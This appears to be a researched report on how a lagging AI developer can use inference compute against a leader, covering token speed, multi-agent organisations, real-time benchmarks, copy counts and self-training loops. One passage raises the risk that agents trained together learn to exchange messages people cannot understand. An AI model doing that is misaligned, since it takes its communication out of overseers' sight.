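When work can't be split, a follower can still try to generate each token faster. The main limit is how quickly a chip can read the model's weights from memory. Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes per second. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes and it uses all of them for every token, one H100 can generate at most 48 tokens per second.

Several chips can each hold part of the model and read their parts at the same time, but they have to exchange intermediate results at every layer. The table assumes that these exchanges take 1.6 milliseconds per token, regardless of the number of chips. Its figures illustrate the trade-off under ideal conditions and are not measurements.

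| Chips per copy | Time per token | Tokens per second | Chip time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 1× |
| 8 | 4.2 ms | 237 | 1.6× |
| 64 | 1.9 ms | 519 | 5.9× |
| Unlimited | 1.6 ms | 625 | unlimited |

Going from eight chips to 64 roughly doubles the speed, but each token takes 3.7 times as much chip time. At 64 chips, most of the delay comes from communication, which adding chips does not reduce. If a follower used 64 chips per copy while the leader used eight, the follower's run would shorten from 2,000 seconds to about 910, still far longer than the leader's 200.

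Serving fewer answers at once also makes each one faster, because the server has to read the stored context of every answer as well as the weights. If a server with eight H100s generates 160 answers at once, each with 3.5 gigabytes of stored context, it produces about 40 tokens per second for each answer. It would produce about 230 tokens per second for a single answer, but its total output would fall by 96%.

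A small model can also draft a few tokens at a time for a large one, which checks them all in a single pass because it can read tokens in parallel. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. If it accepts each drafted token 80% of the time and the small model drafts four at a time, each pass produces 3.4 tokens on average. If drafting a token takes 5% as long as a pass by the large model, the two models together write about 2.8 times as fast as the large model alone. The speedup is smaller for text that is hard to predict. With the right acceptance rule, quality doesn't change. This takes extra arithmetic, because the large model also processes the tokens it rejects.

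Some specialised chips avoid the memory limit by keeping the weights in very fast memory on the chip, but that memory is small. A first-generation Groq chip holds about 230 megabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model would need more than 300 of them.

Compressing the weights or choosing a smaller model reduces the data to read but can make the answers worse. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how long Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models took to make a decision. The 14-billion-parameter model took 1,302 milliseconds with 16 bits per weight, 801 with eight and 489 with four, but its four-bit decisions were useless. With eight bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model took 394 milliseconds and the 3-billion-parameter model took 222.

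### Agents trained to work under a time limit

In *Avalon-M1* (November 2026), Zarov and colleagues trained a model to organise its own copies under time pressure. Avalon-M1-Mini has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. One copy acts as chief executive, plans the work and hires up to eight specialists, which are copies of the same model with different instructions. They share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of any other's work.

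During training, every organisation had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five. All its members received the same reward, based on what the organisation had achieved before time ran out. There was no bonus for finishing early, so working in parallel increased the reward only when it let the organisation get more done before the limit.

#### What derived latency measures

Real waiting times on a shared cluster depend on how busy it is, so Zarov and colleagues calculated a "derived latency" from the record of each run, following a method in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent has its own clock, which advances by one second for every 15,000 new tokens the agent reads, one second for every 50 it writes, and the measured time of each tool call. A newly hired agent's clock starts at the chief executive's current time. When an agent receives a message that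 was sent at a later time than its own clock shows, its clock moves forward to that time. The latency of the whole task is the latest time on any agent's clock at the end.

For example, suppose the chief executive writes a plan of 1,000 tokens and hires two specialists. One writes 5,000 tokens and the other 2,000, and the chief executive then writes a final answer of 1,000. One agent would take 180 seconds to write all 9,000 tokens. But the longest chain of dependent work is only 7,000 tokens, so the derived latency is 140 seconds, plus a little for reading.

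This method assumes that each of the nine agents writes as fast as one agent running alone. That is reasonable for a follower with plenty of spare chips, but an operator with a full data centre would see a smaller gain.

#### Similar scores in a third of the time

The researchers compared an eight-specialist organisation with two other ways of using extra compute. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked independently, and another copy of the model read their answers and records and chose one answer. The three methods had similar average scores across 12 benchmarks. The organisation was about three times as fast as the single long run and 1.8 times as fast as the independent agents, whose final answer had to wait for the slowest of the eight and then for the selector.

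However, averages hide some large differences in quality. The table combines the scores with the derived latencies that Zarov and colleagues give for individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Other method | Its score and time | Organisation's score and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (olympiad proofs) | One long run | 38.8%, 132 min | 39.0%, 48 min |
| SWE-Bench Pro | One long run | 29.4%, 187 min | 23.5%, 46 min |
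| SWE-Bench Pro | Independent agents | 25.5%, 108 min | 23.5%, 46 min |
| Terminal-Bench | Independent agents | 49.4%, 106 min | 41.6%, 32 min |
| BrowseComp | Independent agents | 35.8%, 78 min | 28.0%, 29 min |

On olympiad proofs the organisation saved time without losing accuracy. On the two coding benchmarks it scored lower than even a normal run by one agent, which solved 27.5% and 48.3% of the tasks. These benchmarks are small (51 and 89 tasks, each run once), so the differences are uncertain, but a follower should not expect a threefold time saving on every kind of work. The organisation did best on professional tasks that divide naturally into parts, scoring 37.0% on JobBench, against 33.0% for the long run and 25.2% for the independent agents.

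Hiring and planning take time, so organisations did badly on short tasks. On HealthBench, where a run lasts under three minutes, the organisation took three times as long as a single agent. In another test, a single agent and an organisation each had a fixed time to research a question before writing a report. The organisation did worse than the single agent with three minutes but better with five, ten or 20. The writing had no time limit, so this was not a strict deadline.

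On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, organisations with two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes. They finished only slightly ahead, scoring 19.2 and 19.8 out of 100 against 18.5, and an organisation with eight specialists never pulled ahead. This kind of teamwork is therefore most useful to a follower when the time limit is between several minutes and several hours.

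### Experiments in which delay costs points

In most benchmarks, nothing changes until the model answers. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used three simple games that continue while the model is thinking: crossing a busy road, steering a snake and cooking with a partner. The game advanced one step each time the model wrote a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the model had not chosen an action by then, the game used a default one.

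An agent that planned at length with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.92 out of 1 at the slowest game speed and 0.05 at the fastest, where it kept carrying out plans for situations that no longer existed. An agent that answered quickly with DeepSeek-V3 kept up at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The best design ran both models at the same time, with R1 planning continuously while V3 read its unfinished reasoning and chose each move. It scored 0.58 at the fastest speed.

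Running two models side by side takes more compute, which a follower may have. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, found a similar benefit with newer models. They simulated software that keeps applying a model's latest decision until another arrives. In one scenario, the system must pause a call recording while a customer reads out card details. They measured the share of time the current decision was correct, averaged over update intervals from half a second to eight seconds.

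| Model | Correct without time pressure | Typical response time | Correct while in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 99.9% | 2.35 s | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low reasoning | 95.8% | 2.13 s | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 81.9% | 1.4 s | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 43.5% | 1.3 s | 30.9% |
| Jev | 62.4% | 0.23 s | 58.5% |

GPT-6 Astra almost never made a wrong decision, but it lost about half the time because it decided too late. Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, was wrong far more often but still did better overall. Speed alone was not enough, since Luna without reasoning answered faster than Astra and did much worse.

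An always-correct model that takes L seconds to respond loses about L seconds every time the right decision changes. Astra's delay lowers its score by about 24 percentage points if the right decision changes every ten seconds, and by about four if it changes once a minute. When updates came eight seconds apart, Astra scored 87.5%, the best of the six main set-ups, and Jev scored 61.6%. Jev's overall lead over Astra came from the shortest intervals between updates and disappeared when Lin and Wang left out those below one second.

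The highest score, 69.5%, came from a fast model, Perplexity Decider, with GPT-6 Astra correcting its answers. Lin and Wang calculated this by combining separate recordings, so they did not test whether the two models would slow each other down. In another pairing, at one-second intervals, letting late corrections from Terra replace newer answers from Jev lowered the score from 56.7% to 49.4%.

#### When the smaller model wins

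In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang and colleagues tested models of different sizes in the fighting game Street Fighter and in simulated trading. In Street Fighter, a 3-billion-parameter model that responded in 195 milliseconds earned a rating of 6.0, while a 7-billion-parameter model that took 354 milliseconds earned 2.3. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was faster still but earned −1.3 because its moves were poor. The game accepts only about five actions per second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds brought no benefit.

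The trading test used prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from one day in August 2024, and faster agents got better prices. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, won, gaining 26.5% when it responded in 713 milliseconds and 17.2% when it took 1,302. Every version of the 7-billion-parameter model in the published results lost money, including one that responded in 394 milliseconds and lost 12.9%. A follower that speeds up a model with poor judgement may only lose money faster. One day of trading is little evidence, though, and the researchers chose how quickly the price advantage shrank with delay.

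Tool delays can also change which model wins. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3 models play text adventure games on fixed hardware, and added a wait after each action. With no wait and a time limit of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models at the game Detective because it could try more actions. With a wait of about 50 seconds per action, all the models took a similar number of actions and the largest did best in every game. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer were too weak to catch up at any speed. Slow tools therefore favour a leader with a better model, even if that model writes more slowly.

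In *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models commanded opposing armies in a wargame on a grid, with equal forces and a limited view of the enemy. When the models took turns with no limit on thinking time, the reasoning model Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its matches, while Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, won 14%. When the game ran in real time, reasoning models often acted too late, and faster models without long reasoning did better.

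#### Training a model to keep up

Models are often bad at adjusting to a time limit. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three-quarters of its usual time on mathematics problems, it finished only 34% of them in time. All the answers it finished were correct, so it lost points because of lateness rather than lack of ability.

A follower can train this weakness away. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the games Frogger and Snake, which kept moving while it reasoned. They also showed the model each new position while it was still reasoning, and gradually increased the game's speed during training. At the highest speed in Snake, a model trained on games that paused while it reasoned scored 0.02. Training on moving games raised this to 0.55, showing new positions during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually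 increasing the speed raised it to 0.85. On a Snake task the model had not trained on, all three changes together raised the score from 0.01 to 0.60. The experiments needed only two Nvidia H200 chips, so a leader could train its model this way too.

### Contests sorted by their time limit

The effect of delay depends on whether a contest is a race or has a deadline. A follower that takes 380 seconds to answer does as well as a leader that takes 38 if every answer within ten minutes counts, but it loses if only the first answer counts.

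Kang and colleagues note that in high-frequency trading, other traders' orders close a price gap within milliseconds, so even their fastest language models would be too slow for the shortest opportunities. A follower has no time for long reasoning or for comparing attempts, so it can use extra compute only in advance, for example to write a simple trading program that runs without a language model. Wen and colleagues tried this approach in their games by having DeepSeek-R1 write programs to choose the moves. The programs helped with crossing the road, where a simple rule works, but did worse than choosing moves directly in the other two games. At this speed, the leader can't use long runs of its best model either, so both sides compete with their fast models and prepared programs.

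Live network defence and military engagements often leave seconds or minutes for a decision. A follower with more chips can watch more computers or track more targets at once, because that work splits easily, but it can't think about each decision for longer than the time allows. For a single urgent decision, such as whether to fire at an approaching aircraft, the follower's delay matters a great deal. If the situation changes only every few minutes, a slower and better answer may be worth the wait, as GPT-6 Astra's results at longer intervals suggest. These are inferences from games and simulations, and real systems also have to wait for sensors, communications and human approval.

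Breaking into a network can take hours or days. In the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. If defenders found and removed every intruder within 24 hours, only the newer model would succeed in a typical run. An attacker with many chips could start many runs and would need only one to finish in time, but more runs would also give the defenders more chances to notice the attack.

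Finding and patching a software flaw before someone exploits it is a race over hours or days. Much of the search can be divided among copies that examine different parts of a program. The search can be quick: the agent Code-Augur, running on an open-weight model, took 2.25 hours to find a known flaw in wolfSSL. Developers then have to test the fix and users have to install it, and extra chips do little to speed up either step. If the update takes a week to reach users, a follower defending its software may lose nothing by finding the flaw two hours after the leader. If the follower is attacking, the delay matters only if the leader's warning leads to a patch within those two hours.

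Extra time can help the leader more than the follower. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that on two tests of writing exploits, Opus 5 was close to the stronger Claude Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with six hours. A follower with a model like Opus 5 might therefore do relatively better in the shorter contest, if it can finish anything useful in that time.

Research usually allows weeks or months, so a follower has time to run long chains of dependent steps and wait for slow tools. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A follower ten times slower would take about 37 days. That delay would matter in a race for credit but would rarely affect the use of the result. It would matter more if the leader used each result to begin the next piece of research, because the follower would fall further behind with every step.

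## How many copies a stock of compute can run

When a task splits easily and leaves enough time, a follower's strength depends largely on how many copies of its model it can run at once. That number is its usable inference capacity divided by what one copy uses:

copies = tokens per second the chips can generate / tokens per second each copy writes.

According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. This assumes each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. If each copy writes 35 tokens per second, roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable, the rack can run about 11,400 copies.

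The usable capacity is smaller than the installed capacity because training, experiments and paying customers also need chips. How much capacity one copy uses depends on the model's size, context length and speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites test results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. The system generated about 32 tokens per second for each of 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 161 tokens per second for each of five. Each copy in the second test ran five times as fast, but the system ran only about 1/300 as many. Agents that spend much of their time waiting for tools generate fewer tokens, so the same chips can serve more of them if there is enough memory for their contexts.

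### What a training cluster can run afterwards

According to Epoch AI, training a frontier model typically takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one instance takes a few dozen. After training, the same cluster can therefore run hundreds or thousands of instances, each of which can serve many sessions at once.

Lukas Finnveden derived a general formula in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, an essay from 2023. Suppose a model has p parameters and takes kp operations to process one token. If its developer trains it on m tokens per parameter, training takes 3kmp² operations, since learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as just processing it. A cluster that finishes the training in N seconds performs 3kmp²/N operations per second. Dividing by kp gives the rate at which it can run the finished model:

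tokens per second = 3mp/N.

Finnveden applied this formula to a cluster that performs 10²¹ operations per second, about a quarter of the world's capacity at the time, and spends a year training one model. With the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and two operations per parameter for each token, the model would have about 16 trillion parameters, and the formula gives 31 million tokens per second. Finnveden's own figure is 23 million, which would be enough for roughly 500,000 copies writing 50 tokens per second each.

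Training a model with ten times the parameters in the same amount of time takes a cluster a hundred times as large. Each copy takes only ten times as much computation to run, so the developer can run ten times as many copies on the larger cluster. If the cluster stays the same size, a larger model means fewer copies.

The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at inference as at training. They are usually less efficient when generating text, because memory speed limits them, so the real number of copies is lower. Overtraining raises the number by reducing the computation each copy needs.

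### Depth against breadth

The more inference compute each task needs, the fewer copies a given stock of compute can run at once. As Ord points out, using 100 times as much compute on each task leaves capacity for only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Suppose a follower has ten times the leader's inference capacity but needs 100 times as much compute per task to match the leader's quality. It can then do only a tenth as many tasks as the leader at that quality. It could match the leader on a few important problems, but not across all the work the leader's model does.

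Finnveden and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, have drawn different conclusions from this arithmetic about the first very capable AI systems.

Finnveden expects many mediocre copies to automate AI research. The world could generate far more tokens per second than it has human AI researchers, so AI would start contributing more than people while each token was still worth much less than a second of a researcher's thinking. The system's strength would come from thinking for a long time, splitting work into small pieces and choosing among huge numbers of proposed solutions. Finnveden thinks it would be easier to supervise than one brilliant model with the same output, because people could follow its individual steps.

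This argument assumes that models will keep needing very large amounts of training data and that running more copies, or running them faster, can make up for weaker thinking. If it can't, people might do most of the research until a much better model suddenly overtook them. There is also less reason to expect easier supervision if developers train groups of agents together, because the agents might learn to exchange messages that people can't understand. Finnveden later acknowledged that OpenAI's o3 might already involve enough training of this kind to undermine part of the argument.

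Greenblatt argued in late 2024 that the first AI systems to match top human experts might instead be few and expensive. Earlier estimates had suggested that a developer could run the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions of people on its training compute. Greenblatt assumed that a leading company would have $15 million worth of compute per hour in about three years, that an expert costs $300 per hour, and that an equally good AI costs ten times as much. The AI could also work about four hours for each hour a person works. This gives

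15,000,000 / 300 / 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents.

Greenblatt's assumption about spending has held up well so far. Greenblatt started from about $570,000 per hour for OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that spending would triple each year, which gives $5.1 million per hour after two years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 million per hour. The assumption that an AI expert costs ten times as much as a human one was only an illustration, and the result is inversely proportional to that ratio.

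Greenblatt thought the scarcity could plausibly last three months or less, because developers keep reducing the compute needed to run models. But even if efficiency improved 50-fold per year, going from 20,000 human equivalents to a million would take a year. By the time expert-level copies were plentiful, a developer could use more compute on each task and might also have a few copies well above human level, which Greenblatt saw as an additional risk. The argument holds only if more inference compute keeps improving results at high budgets. If the gains shrink quickly, a developer may get more value from running many copies that each use less compute.

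The two arguments are partly compatible, because a single system that uses a lot of compute may consist of many mediocre steps, and Finnveden counts some such systems as "lots of mediocre thinking". A follower that relies on inference compute is in the position Greenblatt describes, because each of its first results at the leader's level will take a lot of compute, so it can produce only a few.

### Why output can grow faster than compute

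A developer trains a model once but can run it any number of times. Epoch AI uses this to argue that doubling all of a developer's compute can more than double its output. Let T be training compute and I total inference compute. The argument rests on two assumptions:

- With the same model, twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies and produces twice the output.
- Training compute can replace inference compute at a constant exchange rate, c, measured as before in orders of magnitude.

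Together these give

output ∝ I × T^c.

Doubling both inference compute (I) and training compute (T) multiplies output by 2^(1+c). In Epoch AI's example, c is 1 and a developer starts with 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10²⁶ for inference. Doubling the inference compute doubles output, because the developer can run twice as many copies. Doubling the training compute instead also doubles output, because the better model gets more done with the same inference compute. Doubling both doubles total compute and quadruples output.

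Under the formula, a follower that can add inference compute but not training compute is at a disadvantage. If c is 1 and the leader doubles both kinds of compute, the follower has to quadruple its inference compute to keep up.

The increasing returns hold even if training compute can replace inference compute only while the ratio between them stays within certain bounds. They end once more training stops improving the model at the task. Epoch AI also leaves out price changes. If a developer doubles the supply of some kind of work, customers may pay less for each unit, so the work's total value can grow more slowly than its volume.

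Epoch AI also models an economy in which AI makes computer chips and uses all of them to train better models and run more copies. Growth then speeds up, because each doubling of the chip stock also leads to a doubling of training compute. The economic model leaves out chip wear and assumes each additional copy adds as much as the first, which is often untrue.

### When more copies add up

When work consists of many separate cases, output grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, as long as there are enough cases. N copies that each finish q cases per day finish Nq cases per day.

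Research usually grows more slowly, because parallel workers duplicate one another's efforts, wait for results and run out of promising ideas. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and often write

output ∝ N^λ,

with λ between 0 and 1. In the newsletter issue *Import AI 475* (2026), Clark reports an analysis by Ord that applies the formula to groups of AI agents. Ten agents get as much done as one agent with three to five times the tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. In one comparison, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same result. Each wrote only half as many as the single agent, so the group could finish in half the time.

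These figures compare a team with one longer run, but Wang and colleagues compared teams with agents that never communicated. On one of their tasks, communication helped as much as using about 17 times the compute. A team can therefore be less efficient than a single long run and still much better than separate attempts. A longer run also helps only if the agent can use the extra tokens, which many agents fail to do.

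The structure of a task sets a stricter limit on how much faster a group can finish it. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulated tasks as networks of steps in which an agent can start a step only after all the steps it depends on are finished. If a task has 1,000 equally long steps and the longest chain of dependent steps is 100, a group can finish at most ten times as fast as one agent. When there are more agents than ready steps, the extra agents have nothing to do.

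Some work is only as good as its weakest step. If each unit of output needs fixed amounts of two inputs, economists write

output = min(A, B),

where A and B are the amounts of output that each input allows. Suppose copies of a model design 1,000 molecules per day and a laboratory can test 20. Running a hundred times as many copies produces 100,000 designs, but the laboratory still tests only 20 per day. The extra copies help only if they choose better molecules to test.

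The same applies to quality. In the "O-ring" model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a project's value is proportional to the quality of each of its steps, multiplied together. If a follower's model is 99% reliable on five steps and 50% reliable on a sixth, the project succeeds 48% of the time. Making the first five steps perfect raises this only to 50%.

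Running 100 times as many copies therefore has very different effects:

| Kind of work | Formula | Output with 100 times as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cases | N | 100 times |
| Linked work, λ = 0.7 | N^0.7 | 25 times |
| Linked work, λ = 0.5 | N^0.5 | 10 times |
| A fixed step already at half its capacity | min(A, B) | 2 times |

Data from OpenAI suggest that a bottleneck can be severe in AI research. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) notes that the company's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens alone had caused the increase, experiments would scale as tokens to the power of about 0.1. But this exponent is not a clean measure of how much extra agents contribute, because experiments also need chips and researchers' attention, and the count doesn't capture improvements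 in the experiments.

Naam concludes that extra agents mostly add speed and help much less with solving harder problems. Ord's results, as Clark reports them, are somewhat more favourable to large groups. Naam extrapolates curves from small numbers of agents to as many as a billion, and acknowledges that there are fewer experiments than one would like.

### How much capacity the world has

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how fast all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6. There were about 3.4 million of these chips, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Dividing the estimates by 35 tokens per second gives the largest number of copies they could support:

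| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Long inputs reduce the number of copies about fortyfold, because the chips must process the input before writing an answer, then reread the stored context for every token they write. This affects agents most, since their contexts are often long. However, Epoch AI treated each request as separate, and agents that reuse stored work from earlier steps could do more work on the same chips.

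*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, projects the number of agents that AI chips could run. The projection is based on expected shipments from 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply. It converts these shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent chips and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip could run. The chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

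A follower with a model that needs less compute could run perhaps 11 to 57 times as many copies on the same hardware, since the hours worked by 140 million to 700 million employees correspond to about 33 million to 167 million agents. The projection covers hours of work but not its quality, and slow data centre construction could delay reaching the full number of agents.

Demand may grow faster than supply. Epoch AI expected the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold per year, while the number of tokens users requested was growing about tenfold. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as many tokens as Meta's staff, or as many as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With the longest inputs, the chips in Epoch AI's estimate could not meet the upper end of that range.

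Epoch AI therefore warned that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents with long contexts. It expected prices for the largest models to rise and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. The comparison is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows which models handle today's tokens, and requests that once needed a large model may soon run on a small one. In a shortage, a follower that plans to rent extra copies may find them expensive or unavailable.

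### Why chip counts mislead

Analysts often compare stocks of chips by how many operations they can perform per second. That works fairly well for training, but generating text also depends on how much memory a chip has, how quickly the chip can read it, and how quickly chips can exchange data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips and expresses a chip's performance as a multiple of a GB300's.

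The growth rate depends heavily on the measure used. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used the index and chip sales data to find that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. The 4.6-fold growth exceeded the 3.4-fold growth that Epoch AI had expected in May, but was less than half the growth in requests.

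Chips can differ greatly in how many agents they run. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded coding sessions, including pauses for tools, and counts how many agents a system can serve at a required speed, according to Nvidia. Wccftech reports that one GB300 chip can run 57.5 agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, while one H200, from an earlier generation, can run 1.4. The difference is 41-fold per chip and about 24-fold per megawatt. Nvidia published these results itself and had reason to choose a test that favours its newest product, so the difference may be smaller for other models.

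Memory explains part of the difference. Suppose a model's weights take up 800 gigabytes. A server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 41 gigabytes per chip for the agents' contexts. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has about 20,700 gigabytes and needs to store the weights only once, which leaves 276 gigabytes per chip. Each time the rack reads the weights, it can also serve far more agents. The H200s would be at less of a disadvantage with a small model that fits easily on either system.

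A follower can therefore have many more chips than its rival and still run fewer copies. By Nvidia's figures, a million H200s can run about as many DeepSeek V4 Pro agents as 25,000 GB300s.

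## Using inference compute to train a better model

A follower that makes a hundred attempts at one task has to pay for a hundred more at the next. It can reduce the gap in quality between its model and the leader's by training its model on the successful attempts, so that a single attempt succeeds more often.

The basic method is a loop:

1. Run the model on many problems, with many attempts or a long search on each.
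2. Keep the attempts that pass a check.
3. Train the model to produce attempts like those.
4. Repeat with the improved model.

A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, so the loop works best on problems that the model sometimes solves.

### From AlphaGo Zero to reasoning models

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, started with an untrained network. For any position, the network gave each possible move a probability and estimated the chance of winning. According to Ord, two copies of the program played 25,000 games against each other, using the network to search through possible continuations before each move. This search produced better moves than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves selected by the search and the winner of each game, and the improved network guided a stronger search in the next round. The rules of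 Go determine the winner, so every game provided a reliable result for training.

After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to zero. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of the loop. Its rating was then 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Training had made the network roughly as good as a professional without any search, but search still added 2,130 points. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind its opponent wins about one game in 200,000.

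DeepSeek's 2025 paper describes a similar recipe for its language model R1. The company first applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to a base model, using mathematics, programming and other questions that a program could check. This alone raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to more than 70%. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied the same kind of reinforcement learning. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing, and retrained the base model on the combined set. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

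R1 still reasons at length before it answers. Ord describes a more ambitious loop, in which a developer trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, lets that model reason at length to give better ones, and repeats the process. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had been seen to do this successfully with language models. The gains might level off quickly, or the process might need a larger model in each round or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming.

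### Paying once or paying on every task

Ord distinguishes between inference at deployment, which answers users' requests, and inference during training, which produces data for improving a model. Suppose a follower makes 100 attempts at each of a million training problems. If the trained model can then do in one attempt what used to take 100, the follower saves 99 attempts on every later task. After about a million tasks, the follower has saved as much compute as it used for sampling, though training also takes some compute.

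For rivals, the main difference is how many copies they can run. A follower that uses heavy inference on every task can run fewer copies, but once it has trained the improvement into its model, it can run as many as before.

Using inference during training also makes theft of the weights a greater concern, because a thief would get a more valuable model without paying for the inference that improved it. Ord argues that weights are less worth stealing when most of the cost lies in running the model.

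Progress may also be harder to see. Customers notice when a model they use takes longer and costs more, but Ord warns that a company could greatly improve the best model it has in training without anyone outside knowing. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the EU market. A leader that can't see its rivals' progress could overestimate its lead, especially since one round of the loop may take much less time than training a new model from scratch.

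### Learning from a weaker model's attempts

Developers often use their strongest model to write training data. A weaker model makes more mistakes, but it can write more solutions for the same money. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared the two at equal cost. Google's Gemma2-9B wrote three solutions to each MATH problem for every one by Gemma2-27B, which has three times as many parameters. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer and trained three models on them.

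At the smaller budget, the 9-billion-parameter model's data covered 11% more problems and had 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. Bansal and colleagues also compared Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which cost 35 times as much per token. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy from training each model on the weaker model's data instead of the stronger model's.

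| Model trained | Gemma2: 3 solutions vs 1 | Gemma2: 30 solutions vs 10 | Gemini: 35 solutions vs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 10.9% |

Gemma2-27B learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. A follower could therefore use its existing model to help train a stronger one. The advantage came from the larger number of solutions, and it disappeared when both Gemma2 models wrote only one per problem. It also shrank as the compute budget grew. When the smaller model wrote 30 solutions per problem and the larger one wrote 10, the smaller model's data covered 6% more problems, down from 11% at a lower budget. Results on programming tasks were mixed.

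Later papers also give mixed results. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* found that small models were often better teachers for small students, although its method also assigned many questions to a 72-billion-parameter model. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) found that the stronger teacher was much better for proofs about computer programs. A model trained on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39% of the tasks within 100 attempts, compared with 15% for a model trained on attempts by OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. This comparison gave both teachers the same process rather than the same budget.

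A model trained partly on another model's output can also outperform that model. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports a model trained on a mixture that was 32% text rewritten by another model. The new model did better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources of web text, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. It also had other text to learn from, since the rewriter did not produce the remaining 68% of the mixture.

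### How wrong answers enter the training data

Checking only the final answer lets through solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Bansal and colleagues read 50 MATH solutions each from a weaker and a stronger model, and found such errors 7% more often in the weaker model's data.

False positives limit training just as they limit repeated attempts. In the earlier example, where 10% of attempts are correct and pass the check and another 5% are wrong but still pass, a third of the training data would be wrong, however many attempts the follower made. A model that learned to imitate this data perfectly would be right 67% of the time. All its answers would pass the check, so another round of the loop would have nothing to filter out. The follower would need a better checker to make further progress.

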